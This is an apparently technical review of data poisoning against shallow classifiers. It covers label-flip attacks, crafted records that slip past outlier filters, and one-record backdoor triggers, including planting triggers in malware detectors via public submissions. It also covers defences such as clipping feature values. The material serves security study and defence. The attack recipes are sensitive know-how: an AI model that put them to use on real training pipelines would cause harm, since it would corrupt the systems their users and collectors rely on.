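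Choosing which labels to flip probably matters more when the attacker wants a smaller loss of accuracy. Random flips also break the linear SVM, but only at shares of 37% to 48%. On synthetic data with a straight true boundary, flipping 20 of 100 labels with ALFA raised the RBF SVM's error from 3.2% to 32.4%, while 20 random flips hardly changed it.

The lowest RBF shares are somewhat suspect because, with 200 training records, the RBF SVM already misclassified more than a third of the test records on connect-4, covtype and ijcnn1 before any attack, so it had little accuracy left to lose. The share of labels ALFA had to flip to break the RBF SVM also grew with the training set. It was larger with 300 records than with 100 on nine of the ten datasets, rising from 1.4% to 3.9% on covtype. Most crowdsourced datasets are far larger than 300 records. For the linear SVM, the share stayed roughly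 level.

Furthest-first flipping, a much simpler rule than ALFA, did almost as well against the linear SVM. It starts with the records farthest from the clean boundary, and with 300 records it matched or beat ALFA on five of the ten datasets. Flipping the nearest records first was less effective than flipping at random and required flipping 55% to 82% of the labels. Honest contributors tend to make their mistakes on borderline records, so their mistakes should do less harm to a linear SVM than the same number of random errors.

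### Tuned SVMs

The 2012 experiments used one fixed setting for how closely the SVM fits its training labels. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tuned the SVMs separately for each of five datasets and trained them on 500 records. With 20% of labels flipped, their optimised attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, while random flips barely raised it to 30%. The attacker again knew the training data and the learner perfectly.

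Their most damaging attack grows many small sets of flips in parallel and keeps the sets that do the most combined harm. On synthetic data with a parabolic boundary, flipping 10% of labels this way raised the RBF SVM's error from 2.5% to 21.8%. Random flips raised it to 5.9%, even though the researchers kept the most damaging of ten random draws. Furthest-first flips raised it only to 2.9%, because a curved boundary can bend around a distant wrong label without changing much elsewhere. On data with a straight boundary, the same attack raised the linear SVM's error from 2.3% to 10%, which falls short of material loss.

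A later comparison also found that chosen flips do more damage than random ones, but it complicates the point about distance. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) attacked RBF SVMs on six datasets and averaged the error over shares of flipped labels from 0% to 30%. One of their attacks was a version of ALFA that picks the flips that tilt the boundary most. On a two-class version of MNIST, the average error was 0.6% under random flips and 17.1% under the tilting attack. The gap was smallest on the splice dataset, where the average error was 24.8% under random flips and 30.5% under the tilting attack.

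Furthest-first flips came within about six points of the tilting attack on every dataset and slightly outperformed it on two. One of those was ijcnn1, where the SVM had the same settings as in 2015. Distant flips can therefore also be effective against some curved boundaries.

### Greedy flips against random forests

Trees change in jumps when a label flips, so attacks that follow a smooth penalty don't work on them. The greedy search described earlier, which picks one flip at a time, works, but using it to choose 500 flips among 5,000 records can require growing 2.5 million trees.

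*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) describes a faster way to search for damaging label flips. One flipped label rarely changes a tree's top split, which depends on thousands of records. The attack, Timber, works out which flips would leave each split unchanged, then regrows the tree only from the first split that a flip would change. On a spam dataset, this cut the attack time from almost seven hours to just over three, with the same loss of accuracy.

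The attacker knew the training data, the algorithm and its settings, and could relabel any record in the positive class. The targets were small forests of 7 to 15 trees. The table shows results when the attacker flipped 10% of all labels. The share of positives is calculated from the class sizes, assuming the positive class is the one that fits the reported F1 scores.

| Dataset | Approximate share of positives flipped | Accuracy before and after | F1 before and after |
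|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (molecules) | two thirds | 96% → 88% | 0.88 → 0.39 |
| Wine | two fifths | 99% → 86% | 0.98 → 0.58 |
| Spambase | a quarter | 94% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.70 |
| Breast-Cancer | a sixth | 96% → 71% | 0.97 → 0.72 |

Three of the four forests reached material loss at or below a 10% record share. On Musk2 the loss was only eight points, but always predicting "negative" would have scored 85%, so the forest was most of the way to collapse. Careful choice of records contributed little to that result, because the attacker flipped more than half of a class's labels, and at that point even random flips within the class can defeat any learner. On Breast-Cancer the attacker flipped a much smaller part of the class and accuracy fell further, which is better evidence that the choice of records mattered.

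Calzavara and his co-authors also tried random flips but omitted the results because the damage was so small, which leaves no ratio to calculate. The closest substitute is Khan and Abusaqer's MNIST forest, which lost less than a point with 20% of labels flipped at random, though that forest was much larger and its task had ten classes.

### Flips chosen afresh in every training round

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, gave the attacker another advantage: it can change its flips while the model is training. Logistic regression usually learns in many small steps, each of which moves the weights along a gradient, the average of the changes that individual records call for. Within one step the flips don't interact, because each record makes its own separate contribution to the average. The attacker can therefore rank them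 exactly. Relabelling a record with features x from class y to class c is worth

(g_c − g_y) · x

where g_c is the part of the honest gradient that adjusts the weights for class c. Flipping the records with the highest positive values turns the step as far as possible from its honest direction. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this is the best choice for a single step, though it may not be the best over a whole training run.

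The experiments tested the attack on multi-class logistic regression, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The attacker could read the model's weights and gradients at all times but could relabel only a limited random subset of records in each round. Flipping 5% of labels per round cut accuracy by 10% to 19%, a substantial loss if those are percentage points. Flipping the same share of labels at random did much less damage.

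The 5% is hard to compare with a share of a fixed dataset because the attacker received a new random subset in each of 200 rounds. If it held 5% of the records each time, the chance that it never controlled a given record was 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. It therefore controlled nearly every record at some point during training. A contributor who labels each record once, before training begins, can't gain control of new records in later rounds.

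A second finding, which applies more directly to crowds, is that for the same number of flips, access to more records can help an attacker more than permission to flip a larger fraction of them. For example, an attacker who can flip 5% of all labels may do more damage by controlling 50% of the records and flipping 10% of those than by controlling 5% and flipping them all.

### What a contributor can actually choose

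Crowd attackers seldom have the access that most of these experiments assume, because the platform usually decides which records they label. Weerasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that assuming full knowledge overestimates the attacker, but justify it as a worst case for the defender to plan around.

If the platform assigns records at random and collects one label for each, an attacker who supplies 20% of the labels can flip only about 20% of the records on any list of targets. To reproduce the ALFA result for the linear SVM on ijcnn1, the attacker would have to flip a particular 17.6% of the records, and so would need to control nearly every contributor. If several people label each record, the attacker must also win the vote on each target.

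An attacker can still choose which of its records to mislabel. In the ten-record example, the attacker might receive some records at random and flip the labels of the two that together do the most damage.

| Records held | Labels flipped | Average movement of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.67 |

One spare record for every two flipped recovers more than half of the advantage, because two of any three records must lie on the same side. But the attacker must then control 30% of the records to flip 20% of the labels. Choosing which labels to flip reduces the share of labels that must be flipped to break the classifier, but not necessarily the share of contributors the attacker must control. Against a linear SVM, it reduced the number of flips needed by a median factor of 1.7. An attacker who has to hold two records for every one it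 flips would therefore need more contributors than one who flips all its records without choosing among them.

If the attacker is limited by access and doesn't mind being conspicuous, it makes more sense to mislabel every record it holds from one class. This keeps the flips from cancelling each other out, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or other people's records.

Not knowing the model hinders an attacker less than not having the records. In *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, Zhao, An and colleagues (2017) computed label flips against five substitute models and applied them to eight victim models. Flips computed against linear substitutes worked significantly better than those computed against nonlinear ones. On a small synthetic dataset, the flips computed against different models were highly similar and mostly fell on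 extreme points. An attacker who doesn't know the collector's algorithm can therefore usefully plan flips with a simple linear model. However, the attacker in this study could see the whole training set and relabel any of it.

The forest experiments also included attackers who knew the data but not the learner. On Musk2, the better of two such attacks reduced F1 from 0.88 to 0.49, about 70% of the loss caused by the most damaging full-knowledge attack, which reduced F1 to 0.34. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker who also lacks the full dataset could train a substitute model on the records they have and use it to choose which labels to flip.

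Furthest-first flipping needs even less preparation, since a person can often tell which records are clear-cut examples of their class. The 2012 study used it to model a malicious labeller who deliberately gets the easy records wrong. For each kind of SVM, random flipping needed about 1.6 times as many wrong labels to cause collapse, based on the median over the ten datasets. But test questions and label-cleaning filters catch wrong answers most easily on obvious records.

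The access problem mostly goes away when contributors supply their own records. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that learns from its users' feedback. An attacker with an account can mislabel the emails in it, and can also send emails to that account to control exactly which words appear under the wrong label.

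## Inserted records with features the attacker sets

A contributor who supplies whole records chooses the features as well as the label, and so can place a record as far from the real data as the collector's software will accept. Distance gives a record more influence over a model that adds up weighted features. The harm from flipping a label is limited by the features the record already has, so one extreme invented record can do more damage than several flipped labels.

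The ten-record example has negatives from −5 to −1 and positives from 1 to 5. The best two label flips moved the least-squares boundary from zero to 3.67 and left three records misclassified. Suppose the attacker instead adds an eleventh record, labelled negative, without changing those ten.

| Position of the added record | New boundary | Original records misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 | 0 |
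| 10 | 1.78 | 1 |
| 15 | 3.11 | 3 |
| 20 | 5.46 | 5 |

Adding one record with a feature value of 15 does as much harm as the two most damaging label flips. At a value of 20, the added record makes the classifier label all ten original records negative, and the attacker controls one of 11 records, or 9.1%. Above 33, the classifier's weight changes sign, and a value of 100 leaves six of the ten original records misclassified.

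Other learners respond differently to extreme values. A decision tree only tests whether a value is above or below a cut-off, so changing a value from 20 to 2,000 has little effect. A stored record that is far from every input has no effect on nearest neighbours and almost none on an RBF SVM, whose measure of similarity fades with distance. Gaussian naive Bayes is more vulnerable because one huge value distorts its estimates of a class's average and spread. An attacker does better against trees and nearest neighbours by inserting ordinary-looking records with wrong labels, which have much the same effect as label flips. The main experiments with crafted features were on linear models.

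### A limit on what any learner can guarantee

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an adversary who writes each training record with probability η and leaves the rest honest. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below e if η is e/(1 + e) or higher, a result restated in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026). Guaranteeing 10% error therefore requires a malicious share below 9.1%. The limit is 4.8% for 5% error and 16.7% for 20% error.

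The argument needs only one ambiguous input. Suppose that input makes up a share e of the clean data, and two candidate rules disagree about its label but agree about everything else. Honest records with this input and its correct label make up (1 − η)e of the dataset. The attacker puts the same input with the opposite label in every malicious record, and these make up a share η. When η = (1 − η)e, or η = e/(1 + e), both labels are equally common, so the data look the same whichever rule is true. Any fixed answer is wrong under one of the two rules and has an error of e there. Collecting more data doesn't help, as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note in *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*.

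A learner that may answer at random can do better, because it gets the disputed input wrong only half the time. The lowest error a fixed answer can achieve is η/(1 − η), and *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) constructs learners whose error approaches half of that. With such a learner, the limit for 10% error rises from 9.1% to 16.7%.

The limit is lower if the attacker can alter existing records, because each alteration removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one. A learner with fixed answers then has a worst-case error of 2η, so altering 5% of the records is enough to rule out a guarantee of 10% error. The figure is the same if the attacker can change only labels but can choose which ones.

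These limits are for the worst possible dataset. Few real datasets have a single ambiguous input that makes up a tenth of the records, so an attacker with 9.1% of a particular dataset may do much less harm. But a smaller share does not guarantee safety, because the learners that reach the limit for fixed answers choose the rule with the fewest mistakes, and finding that rule is often computationally infeasible.

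A learner that minimises the number of training mistakes has some protection against inserted records. If an attacker adds records equal to 3% of the clean data, the learner makes at most three more mistakes per hundred clean training records than before, because otherwise the old rule would make fewer mistakes in total. Linear SVMs and logistic regression instead minimise penalties that grow as a record falls further on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and adding 3% has raised an SVM's test error by 21 percentage points.

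### Whether poison can produce a chosen model

Lu and colleagues worked out how much poison an attacker needs to produce one particular set of weights, the target model. Training settles where the records' gradients average out to zero. At the target weights w, the clean records still have some average gradient g, so the poison has to cancel it:

g + r·p = 0

Here r is the added ratio and p is the average gradient of the poisoned records. If no set of records satisfies this equation, the attacker cannot reach the target at that ratio.

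For least-squares regression, a record with features x and label y has the gradient (w·x − y)x, which the attacker can make as large as they like if x has no limit. Any amount of poison above zero can therefore cancel the clean gradient, so there is no positive threshold. Lu and colleagues confirmed this on two-dimensional synthetic data. Their attack reached the target at every poisoning ratio they tried, and the poisoned records lay further from the clean data when there were fewer of them.

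Logistic regression is different because a record that already fits the model has almost no pull. Multiply w by a record's gradient and the result depends only on the record's margin m under the target model:

−m/(1 + e^m)

Misclassified clean records have negative margins, so they make this quantity positive, which means that they pull the weights back towards zero. To hold the weights in place, the attacker needs records that make it negative. A small positive margin contributes little, and a very large one contributes almost nothing because the record already fits. The best margin is about 1.28, where the quantity is −0.2785, and moving the record further away can't improve on that. The added ratio must therefore satisfy

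r ≥ (w·g)/0.2785

If w·g is 0.05, the attacker needs an added ratio of about 18%, or a record share of about 15%. If w·g is negative, there is no minimum.

This threshold applies to reaching one particular target model, not to causing a given loss of accuracy. Suppose a target model gives every clean record a margin of either 2 or −2 and misclassifies 14.4% of them. Then w·g is 0.05, as in the example above. Halving all the weights changes no predictions, so the model still misclassifies 14.4%, but the margins become 1 and −1 and w·g falls to −0.125. If the features have no limit, the attacker can reach this second model, which makes the same errors, with any amount of poison, however small.

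Lu and colleagues observe more generally that shrinking a target's weights towards zero lowers its threshold towards zero without changing its predictions. An attacker who wants wrong predictions and doesn't care how confident the model is can therefore pick a target that is easy to reach.

### Logistic regression above and below the threshold

Lu and colleagues tested the formula with an attack called gradient cancelling. It copies random clean records, keeps their labels, and adjusts their features until the copies' gradient cancels that of the clean data as nearly as possible. The researchers then retrained the model from scratch on the clean and poisoned records.

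The clearest test used 200 records in four small clusters, which logistic regression classified perfectly before the attack. Every target model misclassified all of them. The attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% when the ratio of added records reached the target's threshold, but not at lower ratios.

Another test used only three clean records and a target whose threshold was about 67%. At an added ratio of 52%, the attack failed at every step size the researchers tried. They then divided the target's weights by 1.1, which lowered the threshold to 51%, and the attack succeeded immediately.

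On MNIST with all ten digits, a high threshold gave little protection. The clean logistic regression was 92.4% accurate and the target model 21.5%. Under the two-class formula, this target's threshold is an added ratio of 115%, or a record share of 53%. With ten classes, the proven minimum added ratio is roughly a quarter of that, about 29%. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under gradient cancelling and two earlier attacks.

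| Added ratio | Record share | TGDA | Gradient matching | Gradient cancelling | Gradient cancelling, target weights halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 23.0 | 44.1 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 4.0 | 8.1 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| 100% | 50% | 9.0 | 12.1 | 67.0 | 79.6 |

At an added ratio of 10%, gradient cancelling provably could not reach its original target, but it pushed the classifier to a different bad model, and accuracy fell by 64 points. In a separate test with an added ratio of 0.8%, accuracy fell by 8.3 points, so the threshold for material loss under this attack is between about 0.8% and 2.9% of records.

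In the same table, the older attacks alone would give very different breakpoints. TGDA, an attack designed for neural networks, never caused material loss, even when half the records were poison. Gradient matching caused it somewhere between 9.1% and 50% poison. A weak attack can make a learner look robust, and a reader can't tell from the accuracy figures whether it really is.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data and the learner. At 3% poison, the loss was 23.1 points when the poison replaced random clean records and 23.0 points when it was added to them. So when an attacker hijacks an account, removing the account's clean records adds little to the damage at these shares.

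### One crafted record among a hundred

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) drew attention to attacks that use crafted features. The experiments trained linear SVMs to tell two MNIST digits apart, using 100 training images. The attack copies a training image, gives it the wrong label, and then changes its pixels in small steps. At each step, it calculates how changing the image would affect the trained SVM, and changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the SVM's loss on a separate validation set. As the attack progressed, the bottom of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

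In the examples they showed, a single crafted image, 1% of the training records, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. This result often makes SVMs look more fragile than they are, because the image came from the best of five runs with different starting points, as the follow-up *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) explains. When the researchers averaged over runs without selecting the best starting point, reaching the same error took at least 4% to 6% of the training data.

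The small training set also helped the attacker. An SVM with 784 pixel weights trained on only 100 records has a lot of freedom to fit a strange image. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) reports that on the full set of 13,007 images of 1s and 7s, 10% poison raised the error by 7.7 points, which is short of material loss. One record in a hundred was enough in the 2012 demonstration, but that doesn't mean 130 records would break an SVM trained on 13,007.

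Attacks have since improved. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) introduced an attack that steers training toward a bad model the attacker has chosen, as gradient cancelling later did. On the same 13,007 images, with a target model that had 15% error, it reduced accuracy by at least 0.8 points more than earlier attacks at an added ratio of 5%, and by at least 8.6 points more at 30%.

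### Attacks that get past outlier filters

An obvious response to extreme records is to delete them. Steinhardt and colleagues tested SVMs trained on data that had passed through two filters. The sphere filter removes records too far from the centre of their labelled class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. The attacker can use any record that passes both filters.

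The researchers searched for a strong attack by repeating two steps. The attacker adds the permitted record with the highest penalty under the current model, and the learner then adjusts to it. The calculation also gives an approximate upper limit on the damage any attack could do against those filters. On the MNIST images of 1s and 7s, most of the resulting poisoned records were at almost the same point on the edge of the permitted region.

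In the first experiments, the filters used the true class centres, an advantage no real collector has. In the second set, they used centres calculated from the poisoned data. The table shows the test error when the attacker adds records equal to 30% of the clean data, which makes them 23% of the total. Dogfish is a set of 1,800 dog and fish photographs, each of which a neural network had already reduced to 2,048 features.

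| Dataset | Clean error | Filters with true centres | Filters with centres from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |

With the true centres, the approximate upper limits on error were 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish, so even an unknown attack should not have raised error much further. When the centres were estimated from the poisoned data, the poison pulled them towards itself. This turned the slab, which let the attacker place records well outside the region originally permitted. Both datasets were still safe when the ratio of added records was 5% or less.

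Text was easier to attack. Adding 750 reviews to the 25,000 in IMDB, a film review dataset, raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the added ratio was only 3% and the filters used the true centres. Inserting copies of real reviews with the opposite label didn't work against the same filters, so the attack succeeded because of its choice of words. IMDB has 89,527 distinct words, and Steinhardt and colleagues attribute its weakness to the many irrelevant ones, which give an attacker plenty of ways to build harmful records that the filters accept.

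*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes three attacks designed to get past five kinds of outlier filter. Some of these filters flag records that are far from their neighbours or that the model fits badly. The attacks place poisoned records close together, so that each has near neighbours and the model is more likely to fit them. They also search only among records that the filters should accept.

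- The influence attack changes the poisoned records step by step to increase the penalty on test data.
- The KKT attack first picks a bad model and then looks for records that make training end there. Gradient cancelling is a refinement of it.
- The min-max attack looks for records that make the training penalty as high as possible, which is easier to calculate than test error.

With filters in place and an added ratio of 3%, the attacks raised the SVM's error from 12% to 29% on IMDB and from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate emails. Both are material losses, with the attacker controlling 2.9% of the records. Steinhardt and colleagues' version of Enron has 4,137 training emails, so the attacker would need to add about 124. About 30% of the training emails are spam, and a classifier that labeled every email legitimate would have an error of about 30% on a similar mix.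 At 24% error, the Enron classifier was therefore also close to collapse.

If malicious contributors submit five times as many emails as honest ones, 0.6% of contributors can supply that much poison. But the attackers knew the training data and the filters, so a real contributor would probably do less damage with the same number of records.

### What limits on feature values achieve

A simpler precaution than filtering outliers is to reject or clip values that no genuine record could have, such as a pixel brighter than white or a sensor reading beyond the device's range. In the ten-record example, one added record at 20 was enough to make the classifier label everything negative. If the collector accepts only values from −5 to 5, the attacker needs five added records at 5 to do the same, which raises the attacker's share of the records from 9% to 33%.

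Limits work by capping how much each poisoned record can pull. In logistic regression, a record's gradient is never longer than its feature vector. If no record's feature vector is longer than R, the cancelling equation therefore requires

r ≥ (length of g)/R

Shrinking the target's weights no longer lets the attacker avoid the threshold, because the clean gradient doesn't usually vanish as the weights approach zero. Suppose the two classes are equal in size and their average records lie one unit on either side of zero. For a target with weights close to zero, the clean gradient has a length of about 0.5. A limit of R = 5 then requires an added ratio of at least 10%, while a limit of 50 requires at least 1%. Limiting the features also gives least squares a threshold, because its gradients are then bounded.

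Lu and colleagues clipped poisoned MNIST images to the range of the clean training data. When the poisoned images equaled 3% of the clean set, or 2.9% of all records, clipping reduced the accuracy loss from 22.8 points to 11.3, which is still material. (The paper gives the unclipped figure as 22.8 in some places and 23.0 in others.) At 10% of the clean set, the loss fell from 63.8 points to 26.8, and at 100% it fell from 67.0 to 29.0.

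Part of the reason is that a limit on each feature is a loose limit on the whole record. An image with all 784 pixels at their maximum of 1 has a feature vector of length 28, far longer than that of a thin digit on a black background. If each feature of an email records only whether a word is present, an email with 100 distinct words has a vector of length 10, and one with all 5,166 words in the Enron vocabulary has a vector of length 72. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes used the same freedom to combine more ordinary words than any honest email contained.

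Limiting the length of the whole record, or its distance from its class, leaves the attacker less room. For the images of 1s and 7s, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* reports an error increase of 1.0 point with a filter and 7.7 points without one. On Dogfish, with 3% poison, the increase was 4.3 points with a filter and 8.7 without. Contributors can't move a limit that the collector takes from the physics of a sensor or from trusted records, but estimating the limit from submissions risks the failure that Steinhardt and colleagues found with poisoned class centres.

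Having to make a real object with the desired features can restrict an attacker further. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that handwritten digits are an easy case because the pixels are the features, so an attacker can draw the calculated image. In spam filtering, the attacker has to write an email that produces the desired features after the collector processes it, and may have to get someone else to label it as intended. If a phone app accepts finished feature values from its users, the attacker doesn't have to make a real object, and if the app also accepts users' labels, the attacker doesn't need anyone else to label the record.

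## Attacks on one class, one prediction or a trigger

An attacker who wants to cause one particular kind of mistake only has to outweigh the records that affect it, which may be a tiny part of the dataset. Such attacks have worked on shallow classifiers when the attacker controlled 1% of the records or less, and in one case a single record, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

### One class

Suppose trucks make up 3% of a traffic dataset. Relabelling half of them as cars corrupts 1.5% of all records and leaves the trucks evenly split between the two labels. An attacker needs fewer flips where trucks and cars are hard to tell apart. For inputs that are trucks only 60% of the time, the earlier formula for one-sided flips gives a threshold of 16.7% of the truck labels, or 0.5% of all records.

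If an attack makes the classifier call every truck a car, and only 3% of the test inputs are trucks, overall accuracy falls by at most three points. Dahme gives the general rule that misclassifying every input in a class lowers overall accuracy by no more than that class's share of the data. An attack confined to a class that makes up less than 10% of the test set therefore can't cause material loss, however well it works. Measuring accuracy for each class would show the failure immediately.

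Dahme's own attack was on a deep network, so it is included only as a contrast with attacks on shallow classifiers. Of about 9,600 recordings of passing vehicles, 84% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, which Dahme counts as 0.5% of the records but which was about a quarter of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. The network then classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

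The unchanged accuracy is odd, though. If the clean network had recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. In a second experiment, Dahme also stamped a patch on the 48 relabelled recordings, so every truck without a patch kept its correct label. The network still classified 94.9% of the unpatched trucks as cars. Dahme attributes this to having too few clean trucks left to learn from, and the paper lists the clean network's rate of this error as approximately zero. But labelling every recording "car" would score 84%, so the clean network may have recognised few trucks to begin with, in which case the 48 flips had much less effect than the headline figure suggests.

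In practice, targeted attacks can also lower accuracy outside their target. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020) reports that poisoning aimed at a whole malware family reduced detection of that family, but overall test accuracy fell rapidly as the amount of poison grew. Poisoning aimed at a single malware sample had less effect on overall accuracy. Against LightGBM, poisoning 6.3% of the training set reduced the detection rate to 20%, while test accuracy remained at 97.5%.

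### One prediction

To change one prediction of a nearest-neighbour classifier, an attacker needs a fixed number of records, whatever the size of the dataset. With 15 neighbours, eight wrong labels form a majority, which is 0.08% of a dataset of 10,000 records and 0.0008% of a dataset of a million. An attacker who can insert records need only add eight copies of the target with the wrong label.

An attacker who can only relabel must control the labels of eight of those 15 records. If the attacker controls 5% of the contributors and each record is labeled by one contributor chosen at random, the attacker will on average label fewer than one of the 15.

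A wrong label anywhere in the training data, not just near the target, can shift a linear classifier's boundary. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target the label the attacker wants. They proved that finding this number is NP-complete, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist, and they derived upper and lower bounds instead.

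- For the upper bound, they add more copies of the target, with the wanted label, than there are training records. They then train a classifier and count the original records it gets wrong. Flipping exactly those labels would make the classifier fit perfectly.
- For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, solve each part exactly, and add up the results.

In one example from a set of handwritten digits, changing two training labels made a linear classifier misclassify a 0 as a 4. The table shows averages over all test records for six of the researchers' 15 datasets. The last column shows how often the target got the intended label when the researchers flipped the labels and trained a new classifier.

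| Dataset | Training records | Labels to change (upper bound) | Record share | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 10.8 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 38.2 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| SST (sentiment), word features | 6,920 | 1,758 | 25.4% | 99% |
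| Loan applications | 11,200 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

Neither end of this table gives a reliable breakpoint. The low counts show that a suitable classifier exists, but ordinary training often produces a different one, which is why the digits attack succeeded only 17% of the time.

The high counts include every record that the fitted line gets wrong, and on noisy data any line gets many wrong. On SST, the standard deviation of the count across targets was only 24, so most of the 1,758 flips probably had little to do with the target.

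An older method, IP-relabel, which Gupta and colleagues ran for comparison, gives a better estimate for SST. It assumes the attacker knows the model and how it is trained. On SST, it needed 67 label flips on average, or 1.0% of the records, and changed the prediction 61% of the time. On the digits, however, it found a set of labels to flip for only 8% of the targets.

The lower bounds rule out very little. The average bound was below one label on 11 of the 15 datasets, but it was 111 labels, or 1% of the records, on the loan data.

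### A white square in the corner

Khan and Abusaqer tested their white-square trigger by stamping it on test images from the nine classes other than the target, class 0. The table shows each learner's results when 400 of the 8,000 training images (5%) carried the square.

| Learner | Dataset | Stamped images classified as 0 | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 98.6% | +0.05 points |
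| Linear SVM | MNIST | 99.6% | −0.70 points |
| Random forest | MNIST | 100% | +0.05 points |
| Logistic regression | Fashion-MNIST | 96.7% | −0.65 points |
| Linear SVM | Fashion-MNIST | 99.3% | −0.50 points |
| Random forest | Fashion-MNIST | 99.2% | 0 |

The breakpoint is probably well below 5%, the lowest share tested, because raising the share to 20% hardly increased the success rate. The extra poison mainly reduced clean accuracy, by at most 3.3 points, for the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST.

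### How one record can plant a trigger

Corner pixels suit a trigger because they are black in nearly every honest image. To see why this matters, take a linear SVM without a constant term, and suppose one feature is zero in every honest record. The attacker inserts m records in which that feature equals r and all the others are zero, labelled positive. Honest records put no constraint on the feature's weight v, so training chooses v to minimise

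½v² + C·m·max(0, 1 − rv)

The first term keeps the weight small, and C sets how heavily errors count. The solution is v = mCr, up to a maximum of 1/r. With C = 1 and r = 1, a single record gives the feature a weight of 1. If the clean classifier scores an input at −2, the attacker can then make the score positive by setting the unused feature above 2. The feature is zero in honest inputs, so their scores don't change.

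The number of honest records doesn't appear in the solution. Against this learner, the attack depends on how many poisoned records there are and how large their feature values are, so no percentage describes its breakpoint. (Some software averages the penalty over the records instead of adding it up. C then shrinks as the dataset grows, and the share matters again.)

If the collector limits the size of feature values, the attacker needs more records. With C = 1 and r capped at 0.1, reaching the maximum weight takes 100 records. Stronger regularisation (a smaller C) also slows the learning of a trigger in this example. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) gradually increases the weight of the poisoned records during training and measures how quickly SVMs and other models start to learn them.

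In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that one record can plant a trigger in a linear classifier. They also proved that predictions on clean inputs stay exactly the same if the honest data has no component in the trigger's direction. The attacker needs to know the size of the training set, the training settings and how large the honest records can be, but doesn't need to see any honest records.

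Their proof also covers attackers who don't know of an unused feature and pick a random direction instead. When records have many features, a random direction is nearly at right angles to most records, so each of those records interferes with it only slightly. But this interference adds up, so the length that guarantees success grows with the number of honest records.

In practice, much shorter records worked. On Spambase, one record among about 2,000 made the classifier give the attacker's label to every test email that carried the trigger. Neither that record nor the trigger was longer than the longest honest record. One record among about 5,000 did the same to a phishing-website classifier. Peinemann and colleagues did not test whether a filter would catch such records.

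### Why random forests follow the trigger

The random forest in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment lost less than a percentage point of accuracy when 20% of the labels were randomly flipped, but it followed the trigger at least as readily as logistic regression did. Both results occur because voting removes only errors that the trees don't share. Randomly mislabeled images have no feature in common, but the 400 stamped images all have the same nine white pixels and the same label, so the trees learn the same rule and voting doesn't correct it.

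Considering only a random subset of features at each split does not prevent this. In the software they used, a forest by default considers 28 of an image's 784 pixels at each split. The chance that these include at least one of the nine trigger pixels is about 28% at one split and 96% over ten successive splits. Each tree therefore gets many chances to separate the stamped images from ordinary ones, and any one of the nine pixels can do it in a single split.

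The square also had more influence on the linear models because Khan and Abusaqer rescaled each pixel by its spread before training them. If a corner pixel is black in every clean image and white in the 5% that carry the trigger, rescaling gives it a value of about 4.4 in a stamped image and −0.2 in any other. A stamped image has nine such pixels, so even modest weights on them can outweigh the rest of the image.

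### Trigger attacks with less than 5% poison

Security companies train malware detectors partly on files that the public submits to shared services. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who submits harmless programs that all carry a particular combination of feature values. Antivirus engines correctly label these programs as harmless. Once a detector has learned to associate the combination with harmless files, the attacker adds it to real malware.

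The attack creates a dense cluster of harmless records around the trigger, and the boundary shifts to fit it. To find good trigger values, the researchers estimated how much each feature contributes to a model's decisions. Their most effective attack chose influential features and gave them values that didn't clearly indicate either class.

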